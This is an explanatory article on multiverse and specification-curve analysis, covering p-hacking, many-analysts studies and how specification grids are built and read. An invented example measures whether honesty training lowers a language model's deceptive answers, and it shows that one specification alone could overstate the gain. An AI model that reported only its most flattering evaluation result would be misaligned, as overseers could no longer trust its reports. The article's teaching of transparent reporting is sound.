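# Reporting every defensible analysis: multiverse and specification-curve analysis when AI agents can run them all

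## Why can the same data support different conclusions?

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible analysis of a dataset and publish all the results, instead of choosing one. In specification-curve analysis, a close relative, they also plot all the estimates in order of size and usually add a statistical test of the whole set. Psychologists, epidemiologists and sociologists developed these methods in the 2010s, as evidence grew that a researcher with one dataset and one question can often reach a positive or a negative finding depending on small decisions in the analysis. The more familiar safeguard against this problem is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results.

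For most of that time, a person had to write and check the code for each analysis, and few people had the patience to do hundreds. AI agents (language models that can write code, run it and act on the output) now do a growing part of this work, including in alignment research, which studies whether AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

### Estimates, p-values and specifications

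Suppose a school district holds a lottery, offers free tutoring to the half of its pupils who win, and wants to know whether tutoring raises marks in the end-of-year exam. The study's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to measure, might be the average number of marks that an offer of tutoring adds across all pupils in the district. But "Does tutoring work?" could also mean the gain among pupils who came to every session, which is a different quantity. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman count the estimand among the things researchers can vary, since a loosely worded question permits several.

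The district calculates an effect estimate from the exam results, say 3 marks. Another lottery draw would have put different pupils in the tutored half and produced a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically stray if the district repeated the whole study many times in the same way. Say it is 1.4 marks. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if tutoring made no difference, an assumption called the null hypothesis. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.03. Many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If it is true, an analyst who runs one analysis, settled in advance, will get a false positive about 5% of the time.

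Now the district has to decide what to do about pupils who joined the school halfway through the year. Leaving them out might move the estimate to 2.2 marks. With the same standard error, p rises to about 0.12, and the press release changes from "tutoring raises marks" to "no significant effect". Reviewers would accept either decision. A point like this in a study, where two or more options could be defended, is called an analytic choice. A specification is one complete analysis, with one option taken at every analytic choice.

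The standard error reflects none of this, because it measures only sampling error. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, gives the example of a room of volunteers who measure a coin's width with rulers and get an average of 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would quadruple the sample and halve the standard error, but by then the rulers would be the main problem, and a micrometer would help more than additional volunteers. The error from a poor specification likewise stays the same size however many pupils the district adds.

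### How the choices multiply

The tutoring study needs only six analytic choices, all of them mundane, to produce a large number of specifications.

| Analytic choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who joined mid-year | keep; exclude | 2 |
| Unusually high or low marks | keep; drop beyond 2 standard deviations; drop beyond 3 | 3 |
| Missing marks | drop the pupil; fill in an estimated mark | 2 |
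| Background variables to adjust for | none; last year's mark; that plus age; that plus age and family income | 4 |
| Scale of the mark | raw; standardised within each year group | 2 |
| Statistical model | treat pupils as separate; group them by class; group them by school | 3 |

The analyst can combine any option in one row with any option in the others, so the full set, called the grid, has 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288 specifications. A seventh choice with two options would double it to 576.

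Statistical theory and established practice mostly don't determine which analysis is right. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reviewed roughly 30 articles in one psychology journal to see how researchers discard reaction times that are too fast to be genuine. Some cut the fastest 2.5%, some cut anything more than two standard deviations faster than the mean, and others used a cutoff of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong. There are formal tools for choosing between models, but Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, point out that the analyst has to choose among several of those too.

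A published study shows how much results can depend on such rules. Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013) reported that fertility affects women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The p-value for this pattern was 0.012 in the first of their two studies, which had 275 women. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, returned to the raw data and listed reasonable alternative rules, taking them where possible from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators. They had five ways to sort cycle days into high and low fertility, two ways to estimate the start of the next period, three ways to sort women into single and attached, and two sets of exclusion rules, one with three options and one with two. These give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 are internally inconsistent. Of the remaining 120,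 7 gave a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 6 (5% of 120), so the original result looks like a chance result too.

### What this does to the false-positive rate

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests of a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, each has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%.

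Tests are independent when the result of one carries no information about the result of another, as with 20 unrelated studies in 20 districts. Specifications are not independent because they reuse the same pupils. If the lottery happened to put stronger pupils in the tutored half, most of the 288 estimates will be too high, whether or not the analyst drops the mid-year arrivals. If 20 specifications always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 5%, the same as for a single specification. For a real set of 20, the chance will normally be between 5% and 64%.

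Simmons and his co-authors measured the inflation by simulation. They generated 15,000 samples for each scenario with no true effect and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant. In one scenario the researcher has two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, and tests the first, the second and their average. Three independent tests would give a false positive 14.3% of the time, and these three gave one 9.5% of the time, about what two independent tests would produce. Other liberties had effects of similar size:

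- adding ten observations per group when the first test fails: 7.7%
- flexibility in how to use participants' gender in the analysis: 11.7%
- running three experimental conditions and reporting whichever comparison works: 12.6%

A researcher who took all four liberties got a false positive 60.7% of the time, roughly the rate for 18 independent tests. So correlation between analyses lowers the false-positive rate compared with the same number of independent tests, but the rate stays high. Correlation also makes the Bonferroni correction, the obvious repair, too strict. The correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so the 48 specifications in the medical example of Mandl and colleagues would require a p-value near 0.001. That threshold treats 48 near-copies as 48 independent tests and would miss many real effects.

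### P-hacking and forking paths

Selective reporting means trying several specifications and publishing those that suit a preferred conclusion. When the researcher selects on the p-value, it is usually called p-hacking or fishing. It need not involve bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the right analysis and a wish for a significant result, and they cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results.

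In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) described a subtler version in which the analyst runs only one test. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when its wording concerns health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can test the men and explain that men are more ideological. If it had appeared only among women, the researcher would have tested the women and explained that women are more sensitive to context. In either case, the researcher runs one test and has a sensible reason for choosing it.

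A researcher who runs only one test can still raise the false-positive rate by choosing that test after seeing the data. In a simplified case, men and women each make up half the sample, there is no real effect, and the researcher tests whichever group shows the larger difference. That test comes out significant whenever either group's test would have, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly double the intended 5%.

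Gelman and Loken put this in notation, where y is the data, φ the set of analytic choices and T the test. A preregistered test is T(y; φ), with φ fixed in advance. Fishing is T(y; φ_best(y)), the best result out of many. The forking-paths case is T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. The p-value assumes the first formula, since it describes what would happen over imaginary repetitions of the study. When φ depends on the data, some of those repetitions would have used a different φ.

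A complete log of the analyses researchers ran exposes p-hacking, but it doesn't show which analyses they would have run on different data. The American Statistical Association stated in 2016 that valid conclusions from p-values require knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but thought the requirement too weak, because readers would also need to know what the researchers would have done with other data.

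### Two ways of responding

In 1983, Leamer complained that economists routinely fitted many statistical models, perhaps thousands, and published the ones they found pleasing. He fitted a regression, a model that relates one variable to several others at once, to state murder rates from 1950 and estimated that each execution deterred 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which explanatory variables were essential and which were doubtful. One who treated only the punishment variables as essential could find that each execution deterred anywhere from about 1 to 23 murders, so executions always appeared to deter murder. One who blamed poverty for murder and doubted the punishment variables could find anything from 26 murders deterred to 12 additional murders per execution. Leamer called an inference fragile if minor changes in assumptions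 could reverse it, and he judged this one too fragile to believe. He wanted researchers to report which assumptions led to which conclusions.

Economists took up the advice only in part. Angrist and Pischke wrote in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* that checking results against alternative models had done some good but had not transformed the field, and they gave more credit to better research design, such as real and natural experiments. Random assignment settles much of the argument about which background variables to adjust for, but it leaves researchers' other choices open, as Simmons and his co-authors showed with a randomised experiment. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. According to their birth dates, and after adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p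 = 0.040). Simmons and his co-authors got this result from real data and legitimate statistics by using flexibility that journals at the time did not require them to disclose.

They proposed, among other remedies, that researchers decide when to stop collecting data before they begin, and that they report results both with and without any excluded observations. Reformers have since taken both ideas much further.

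In preregistration, researchers post a dated analysis plan to a public registry so that their choice of analysis, φ, cannot depend on the data, y. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers also assess the question and the plan before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are, which removes much of the motive to search for a publishable result. Clinical trials have long been preregistered, though Mandl and colleagues note a dispute even there about whether the plans are detailed enough. A plan to "exclude outliers" without a threshold, for example, leaves the choice open. Exploratory questions and complicated datasets are even harder to plan for. And a perfectly specified plan produces only one specification, so it can't show whether the other 287 would have agreed.

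Reporting everything extends the second idea, and several groups arrived at it within a few years of one another. In *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015) examined how 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables relate to mortality in a US health survey. They had 13 possible adjustment variables, which can be included or left out in 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and they called the variation in results across such choices "vibration of effects". Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) applied their method to three published findings in *Specification Curve*, a working paper that reached a journal in 2020, and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Katherine Holsteen developed a similar approach called multimodel analysis, and Steegen and her co-authors introduced the term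 "multiverse". All these methods make papers less clear, since hundreds of partly conflicting results may leave readers without a conclusion.

Steegen and her co-authors expected most multiverses to be smaller than their own, which had 120 and 210 specifications. Rohrer and colleagues now consider those numbers small and point to analyses with thousands or billions of models, including a 2018 paper by Muñoz and Young with "We ran 9 billion regressions" in its title. Computing time therefore stopped being the main obstacle some years ago. The main obstacle became the labour of thinking of the options, writing the code for each and checking that it ran correctly. AI agents can take over much of that labour, and they are as useful to a researcher who means to publish all 288 tutoring estimates as to one who means to publish only the most flattering. What changes, for honest and for selective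 reporting, when running another specification takes almost no effort?

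## How much do independent analysts disagree about the same data?

Researchers measured how much human analysts disagree before AI agents could run the analyses. In a many-analysts study, the organisers give many independent teams the same dataset and question, let each team analyse the data as it thinks best, and compare the answers. In a multiverse analysis, one team combines every option it can think of, whereas a many-analysts study collects the analyses that different teams choose. The organisers publish every team's answer, which removes most of the motive for p-hacking, so the remaining disagreement is mostly among researchers who are trying to get it right.

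### Red cards

The best-known example is *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, in which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows gave the number of matches one player had played under one referee and the number of red cards he had received from that referee. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

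The organisers recruited analysts through Twitter, academic blogs and word of mouth, and 29 teams with 61 members completed the project. Each team chose a method, received comments on it from about five other teams that had not seen its results, and could then revise the method.

Silberzahn and colleagues converted every team's answer to an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. The odds are the probability of getting a red card divided by the probability of not getting one, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The median across teams was 1.31, or 31% higher odds for very dark-skinned players, and the estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, nine found no significant relationship, and none found a significant negative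 one.

The full range makes the teams look further apart than most of them were. The two largest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of values that sampling error leaves plausible) of 1.03 to 11.47 and 0.11 to 78.66. Fifteen of the 29 estimates fell between 1.21 and 1.39. The split of 20 to 9 also exaggerates the disagreement between some teams. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but only one result was statistically significant, because its interval was 1.04 to 1.57 and the other's was 0.77 to 2.13.

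The teams differed most in what they adjusted for, using 21 different combinations of background variables. Every team included the number of games played, but the only other variable in more than half of the analyses was the player's position. Their statistical models ranged from simple linear regression to Bayesian clustering. During the group discussion, one team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain several of the non-significant results. Some analysts doubted that these variables belonged in the analysis, because players change clubs and the data gave only the club and league at the time of collection. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used them to rerun their models without them and decide whether to change their final answer. The published spread therefore comes from answers that had been through two rounds of criticism.

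### Brain scans, immigration and financial markets

In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans, taken while volunteers decided whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test nine hypotheses about which regions would respond. No two teams processed the scans the same way. On average, about one team in five disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, which is a lot because at most half can disagree with the majority on a yes-or-no question.

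Breznau and colleagues (2022) reported results from 73 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. These teams disagreed more deeply than the football analysts had. More than half of their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the rest included significant effects in both directions. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, describe this as disagreement about the sign of the effect.

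Menkveld and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these projects in finance. They gave 164 teams the same trading data and six hypotheses about market quality, which is roughly how cheaply and efficiently investors can trade. The project involved 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work, according to Gao and Xiao, who later repeated the design with AI agents. Menkveld and colleagues called the spread of estimates across teams the nonstandard error. It was similar in size to the ordinary standard error, which measures only how much estimates vary from sample to sample.

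The tutoring study's estimate was 3 marks, with a standard error of 1.4. Suppose many teams analysed the same exam results and their estimates also had a standard deviation of 1.4, which is the nonstandard error. If the two kinds of error are independent, their squares add, so the combined error is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.0 marks. The estimate is then 1.5 combined errors from zero, instead of 2.1 standard errors, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to about 0.13. Quadrupling the number of pupils would halve the standard error to 0.7 but leave the nonstandard error at 1.4, so the combined error would fall by only about a fifth, to 1.6 marks.

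This puts a number on Leamer's point about the rulers. But the comparison between the two errors depends on the size of the dataset, because a very large dataset gives a tiny standard error, and almost any disagreement between teams will look big beside it. The arithmetic also assumes that all the teams are estimating the same quantity, which critics of the red-card study dispute.

### A hundred published claims

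The organisers of these projects may have picked datasets that leave unusual room for choice, or questions on which their field has no settled method. If so, their results are close to a worst case. To check this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) examined ordinary published research in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, a *Nature* paper with several hundred contributors. They took 100 studies from a stratified random sample of articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and selected one claim from each. At least five analysts independently tested each claim on the original data, and 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses in total.

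Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they produced one statistical result to compare with one result in the original paper. Where the paper contained several candidates, the organisers specified details such as exclusions so that only one matched, but left the choice of statistical method open. The two tasks produced different figures that are easy to confuse because both round to 34%.

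For 34 of the 100 claims in the first task, every reanalyst concluded that the data supported the original claim. Most press accounts report this figure. Unanimity is a strict standard, since one dissenter out of five is enough to break it. Of the individual reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. For 80 of the 100 claims, more than half of the reanalysts agreed with the original.

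If each reanalysis independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree on about 22% of claims. The actual share was 34%, which suggests that dissent was concentrated in some of the claims. That share would probably have been lower with ten analysts per claim, because unanimity becomes less likely as the number of analysts grows.

The second 34% is about the size of effects. Aczel and colleagues converted results to Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within them. They counted a reanalysis as matching if its effect size was within 0.05 of the original, and 34% of the 396 available estimates were. All the reanalyses matched in only 5 of the 95 studies with a usable original effect size. With a tolerance of 0.20, 57% of estimates match, and all the reanalyses match in 23% of studies. But that tolerance is generous,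 since the median original effect was 0.43 and an estimate little more than half as large would still match.

Analysts therefore agreed about conclusions much more often than about magnitudes, and some of the publicity obscured this distinction. About three-quarters of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original researchers, but the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law described the analysts' conclusions as "completely different" in its press release *Same Data, Different Results* (2026).

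The reanalysed effects were also smaller. The mean fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Both analyses used the same data, so a lucky sample is an unlikely explanation, and the difference probably comes from the choice of analysis. Aczel and colleagues say their results could mean that the original authors selected specifications that gave larger effects, that the reanalysts leaned towards smaller ones, or both.

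All the reanalysts backed the original claim for nearly half of the experimental studies but for fewer than a third of the observational ones, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Their estimates also varied more for observational studies. Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts less to decide because they have fewer variables and more control over how the data arise. Estimates that matched the original came from studies of about the same size as estimates that did not, so larger samples did not improve agreement with the original.

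### Expertise and prior beliefs

There is little evidence that the odd answers come from weaker analysts. Silberzahn and colleagues identified nine teams with the most statistical training and teaching experience. Of these, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the other teams, and their median odds ratio was 1.39 compared with 1.30. But the estimates were about equally scattered in the two groups. The analysts also rated one another's methods, and teams whose plans earned consistently high ratings had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the others. Later, specialists in each technique scored the final analyses on seven possible flaws, such as dropping too many cases or ignoring the number of games played. These scores had almost no correlation with the size of the estimate (r = 0.06).

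The *Nature* project produced a similar result with more analysts. The share of estimates that matched the original did not rise or fall with analysts' ratings of their own statistical expertise, but most rated themselves near the top of the scale, which left few self-declared beginners for comparison. Peer evaluators also rated a subset of the analyses, and the original claims were supported slightly more often by analyses rated medium than by those rated high. Aczel and colleagues do not know whether the difference is noise or whether more sophisticated methods are more varied.

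Prior belief is harder to rule out as a source of disagreement. Silberzahn and colleagues asked team leaders four times how likely they thought it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The leaders' beliefs before seeing the data correlated only weakly with their teams' final estimates (0.14), but their beliefs at the time of the final report correlated more strongly (0.43). This suggests that the leaders learned from their results and hadn't simply found what they expected. However, with 29 teams the confidence interval around 0.14 runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior belief could well have had a moderate influence.

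Borjas and Breznau looked for such an influence on a more political question. Breznau's project had asked its researchers for their views on immigration policy before they analysed the data, and Borjas and Breznau compared those views with the estimates of 158 researchers in 71 teams. Teams that favoured immigration estimated that it had more positive effects on public support for welfare, and teams that opposed it estimated more negative effects. Teams with strong views in either direction also tended to get lower peer ratings for their methods. Researchers have since used the same data to test AI analysts.

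All of those teams had the same data and the same hypothesis, so the difference must have come from the specifications they chose. This could happen without cheating, because a researcher who expects immigration to erode support for welfare may stop checking when a model shows this and look for a problem when it does not. Borjas and Breznau could not assign political views at random, so teams on the two sides may also have differed in other ways, such as discipline or training. Still, the difference is the clearest evidence from these projects that researchers' preferences affect their results even without pressure to publish a significant finding.

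### Different readings of one question

Auspurg and Bruederl (2024), in *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, explain the idea behind many-analysts studies: the more the results vary, the more uncertain the answer. This works only if the teams are answering the same question. In an earlier reanalysis of the red-card data, the two sociologists argued that the teams were not. They read the teams' reports and found at least four interpretations of "are dark-skinned players more likely to receive red cards?":

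- **Do dark-skinned players receive more red cards?** This calls for a simple comparison with no adjustment for anything else.
- **Do referees treat otherwise similar players differently because of their skin tone?** The analyst has to adjust for legitimate reasons for a difference, such as playing position, because defenders get more red cards. The analyst must not adjust for consequences of a red card. Goals scored is one of these, since a player who is sent off and suspended has less time to score.
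- **Which variables best predict red cards, and is skin tone one of them?** Here the analyst includes whatever improves the prediction, goals scored among them.
- **What might an unusual method turn up?** Some teams knew that others would cover the standard approaches and deliberately tried something exotic.

Each of the first three has a different estimand, so their correct answers would differ even with perfect data. The two sociologists chose the second, about discrimination, and ran a multiverse analysis for it. They treated age, height, weight, playing position and club or country in three ways each, and the player's share of victories in two, which gives 3⁵ × 2 = 486 models. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31. All the estimates were above 1, and their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the 29 teams. The player's club, one of the variables the original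 teams had argued about, affected the estimate most, lowering it by 0.12 on average.

The drop from 0.45 to 0.06 overstates the effect of a shared question. Much of the 0.45 comes from two teams with estimates near 2.9, and the standard deviation of the other 27 is about 0.18. For the ten teams that had clearly been studying discrimination, it was 0.10, which is probably a fairer measure of that effect and is still a large improvement. Some of the narrow spread among the 486 models also arose because they were all logistic regressions, built by two people who shared one view of which variables belong in the analysis. However, a separate multiverse analysis by Young and Stewart allowed many more kinds of model and produced a very similar distribution.

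The clearer question brought the estimates closer together but barely changed how often they were significant. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a significant result, compared with 69% of the teams. The estimates were still so close to the threshold that the choice of variables determined which side they fell on.

Aczel and colleagues accept that vague hypotheses are a plausible source of disagreement, but they could not test this because they deliberately worded their claims in conceptual terms, which left reanalysts to decide what to measure. Published papers are often just as vague. Readers of a single article reporting that referees are biased don't usually learn which of the four questions the author answered, or that there were four. An unclear question therefore accounts for a good part of the spread in the red-card study, and the remedy for that part is to fix the estimand before counting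 how many analyses agree.

### What a count of analysts can show

The 69% in the red-card study is the share of volunteer teams that found a significant effect, not the chance that the effect is real. Seventy-seven researchers expressed interest, 33 teams submitted a first analysis and 29 finished. For the *Nature* project, 1,141 people signed up and fewer than half submitted an analysis, usually of a study they had chosen to suit their expertise. A method that is popular among such volunteers gets counted many times, and a method that few of them know may not appear at all. A multiverse analysis avoids that problem by counting each specification once, but the share of specifications that find a significant effect is not the probability that a claim is true either.

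Five analysts are also too few to reveal every reasonable answer to a question. The *Nature* project had other features that could push its figures in either direction:

- The organisers left out studies if they couldn't get the data or if an attempt to reproduce the published result failed. The studies that remained were probably sturdier than average.
- Reanalysts had the original article in front of them, which may have drawn them towards its method.
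- Researchers like to have something new to say, which may have drawn some of them away from it.

Some of the disagreement comes from error, so a count of dissenting analysts can include bugs as well as defensible alternatives. One team in the red-card study mislabelled the referee's country as the league's country. In the *Nature* project, peer evaluators judged written descriptions of the methods and did not check whether the code carried them out. Aczel and colleagues concede that weak analysis may explain some of the differences, but that the original authors may have been the ones who made the mistake.

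Agreement among analysts who share a dataset also can't show whether that dataset is missing an important variable. After all the red-card analyses were in, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown. The two sociologists found an effect in the same direction in all 486 of their models, but they did not trust it as evidence of discrimination. They calculated that a missing variable correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect non-significant. One candidate is the exact number of minutes each player spent on the pitch, which the dataset did not include. The sociologists thought it fairly likely that a fuller dataset would make the effect disappear.

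Both groups of organisers also considered whether preregistration would have helped. Silberzahn and colleagues imagined requiring all 29 teams to register their plans before seeing the data. This would have ruled out p-hacking and forking paths, but the teams would have registered 29 different plans, and their estimates would have been just as far apart. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to shrink or remove the gap between original effects and the smaller reanalysed ones, because that gap may come from selective reporting, but to do little about the spread among analysts. Registering an analysis in advance gives no reason to think it is better than the alternatives.

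Many-analysts studies measure the spread, but few researchers can recruit and pay enough analysts to run one. Aczel and colleagues chose five analysts per claim because they judged they could recruit at most 500, and they paid most of them $100 for each reanalysis. A multiverse analysis needs only one team, but that team has to think of the options that dozens of other analysts would have thought of.

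## How is a multiverse analysis or specification curve built and read?

Multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis start the same way. The researcher lists the analytic choices and the options for each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs every remaining specification. The two methods differ mainly in how they display the results. The example below and its numbers are invented.

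A lab has trained a language model to be more honest and wants to know whether the training lowered its rate of deceptive answers. The researchers give the model the same 200 prompts before and after the training. A grader model, a language model that scores another model's outputs, labels each answer as deceptive or not. The estimate is the drop in the share of answers labeled deceptive, in percentage points.

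### Listing the choices and their options

*Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short et al., 2026), points out that researchers make discretionary choices when they collect, process and analyse data. The lab chooses its prompts during data collection, from three sets of 200: sales conversations, questions about the model's own work (self-report) and role-play. It makes the other two choices during processing. The lab can use grader A or grader B. When the model refuses to answer, the lab can count the refusal as not deceptive, since the model told no lie, or exclude refusals and calculate the rate among the remaining answers.

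These choices take different amounts of work. Changing the refusal rule takes one line of code, while adding a second grader means scoring every answer again. A new prompt set requires new answers from both the untrained and trained versions of the model, so the lab needs to have kept a copy of the untrained one.

Researchers usually find options by looking at what others in the field have done. In *Specification Curve Analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson give their reasons for each option in a reanalysis of a study by Jung and colleagues (2014). That study reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Jung and colleagues had dropped two storms as outliers, Katrina with 1,833 deaths and Audrey with 416. The reanalysis uses six rules for outliers: drop no storms, drop Katrina, drop both, or drop both along with the one,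 two or three most damaging storms that remain. It also includes a regression of the logarithm of deaths, partly because a well-cited paper on deaths from natural disasters had used one.

Simonsohn and his co-authors also left out some options. They rejected a model designed for data with many zeros, partly because only about 10% of the hurricanes had killed nobody. They also kept to the original list of hurricanes rather than adding tropical storms, which would have more than doubled the sample, because most researchers can't expand their data so easily. The size of a grid therefore depends on many small judgements, and deciding which options belong in it is difficult.

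### Removing combinations

The lab's choices give 2 graders × 3 prompt sets × 2 refusal rules = 12 specifications, and all 12 make sense. Larger grids usually contain some contradictions. The fertility study that Steegen et al. reanalysed had two measures of a woman's cycle length, the one she reported as typical and the one computed from the dates of her last two periods. Some specifications excluded women whose cycles were irregular by one measure, then estimated the start of the next period from the other. Steegen et al. removed these 60 inconsistent combinations.

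Researchers also remove options that are nearly identical. For example, they add a small constant to a variable that can be zero before taking its logarithm, and Simonsohn and colleagues say that log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) should count as one option. Including both would double the number of specifications that use a logarithm without testing anything new.

If the grid is still too large to run, they suggest running a random sample of a few thousand specifications.

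### Running the 12 specifications

With grader A and the sales prompts, the lab gets these counts:

| 200 sales prompts, grader A | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 40 | 24 |
| Refusals | 20 | 90 |
| Other answers | 140 | 86 |

If the lab counts refusals as not deceptive, the rate falls from 40/200 to 24/200 (20% to 12%). If it excludes refusals, the rate falls from 40/180 to 24/110 (22.2% to 21.8%). A standard test that treats the two batches of answers as independent samples gives a p-value of 0.03 for the first comparison and 0.94 for the second.

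The two results differ because the trained model refuses 90 prompts instead of 20. When it does answer, it deceives about as often as before. The better rule depends on what the lab wants to know. Counting refusals as not deceptive measures how often a prompt leads to a deceptive answer, while excluding them measures how often an answer is deceptive, so these are arguably two estimands. Excluding refusals can also skew the comparison, because the 110 prompts the trained model still answers may be easier or harder than the 180 it answered before.

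Refusals rise from 10 to 60 on the self-report prompts and from 20 to 40 on the role-play prompts. The table below gives all 12 results, starting with the largest fall.

| Fall (points) | Deceptive rate | Grader | Prompts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 20.0% → 12.0% | A | sales | not deceptive |
| 7.5 | 22.5% → 15.0% | B | sales | not deceptive |
| 7.0 | 24.0% → 17.0% | B | self-report | not deceptive |
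| 6.0 | 19.0% → 13.0% | A | self-report | not deceptive |
| 4.5 | 22.5% → 18.0% | B | role-play | not deceptive |
| 4.0 | 18.0% → 14.0% | A | role-play | not deceptive |
| 2.5 | 20.0% → 17.5% | A | role-play | excluded |
| 2.5 | 25.0% → 22.5% | B | role-play | excluded |
| 1.4 | 20.0% → 18.6% | A | self-report | excluded |
| 1.0 | 25.3% → 24.3% | B | self-report | excluded |
| 0.4 | 22.2% → 21.8% | A | sales | excluded |
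| −2.3 | 25.0% → 27.3% | B | sales | excluded |

Only the top row has a p-value below 0.05. A lab that published that row alone could truthfully report that training cut deceptive answers by two-fifths (p = 0.03). In the bottom row, the rate of deceptive answers goes up.

### The ordered curve

The table is a specification curve turned on its side. The usual version plots each estimate as a dot, ordered from the smallest on the left to the largest on the right. A panel underneath has one row for every option, with a mark below each estimate that used it. If an option's marks bunch at one end, the option pushes the estimate in that direction, and if they are spread evenly, it makes little difference. In the lab's table, the six specifications that count refusals as not deceptive fill the top half, while graders A and B are mixed throughout.

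The hurricane study led to a public argument that this kind of display can help with. The journal published four critical letters, each with an analysis in which the effect of the names disappeared. In two letters, critics objected to the treatment of the deadliest storms. In another, they argued for an extra term combining a storm's intensity with the damage it caused, and in another, they argued that damage should not be in the model. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications, and their estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 additional deaths for a storm with a feminine name. Feminine names went with more deaths in 1,704 specifications, but only 37 of those results were statistically significant.

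The panel of choices also showed that, even with the original list of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant. Readers could therefore judge the finding fragile without deciding who was right about the disputed choices. Only unusual combinations of choices gave a negative estimate, such as leaving out the year, using the logarithm of damage and fitting an ordinary linear regression. A critic could have published one of the about twenty specifications like that, but the curve shows that such a result would have been untypical too.

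The other two findings come from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who answered real job advertisements with invented CVs. They gave some applicants distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal, and gave the rest names such as Emily or Greg. They also improved some CVs, for example by adding a certificate or closing a gap in employment. They concluded that applicants with Black names got fewer calls from employers and gained less from a better CV.

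For these findings, Simonsohn and colleagues varied the sample (everyone, men only or women only), the regression model (two options) and the measure of CV quality (15 options), which gives 3 × 2 × 15 = 90 specifications. They used so many measures of quality because the improvements differed between advertisements. One measure recorded whether a CV was assigned to the better group, another counted the improvements, and several used part of the data to predict how many calls each CV should attract.

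| Finding | Specifications | Median estimate | In the predicted direction | Also significant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names, more deaths | 1,728 | 1.63 more deaths | 1,704 | 37 | not robust |
| Black names, fewer calls | 90 | 3.1 points fewer | 90 | 85 | robust |
| Black names, less gain from a better CV | 90 | 2.0 points less | 79 | 13 | weak |

The verdicts also take into account a joint test of each set of specifications.

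The 90 out of 90 result is weaker evidence than 90 separate checks would be. Simonsohn and colleagues used the same grid for both findings about names to simplify the presentation, and they note that the grid suits the finding about CV quality better. Because the experimenters assigned names at random, changing the measure of CV quality should barely affect the gap in calls between the two groups of names. Most of the variation in the curve for that gap probably comes from the six combinations of sample and model. Agreement across those six is still good evidence.

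### The grid of p-values

Steegen et al. displayed p-values instead of estimates, using a histogram and a grid. The histogram shows how many specifications fall in each range of p-values, with a line at 0.05. If there is no effect, one would expect it to be roughly flat on average. The grid has one cell for each specification, which is grey if the p-value is below 0.05 and white otherwise.

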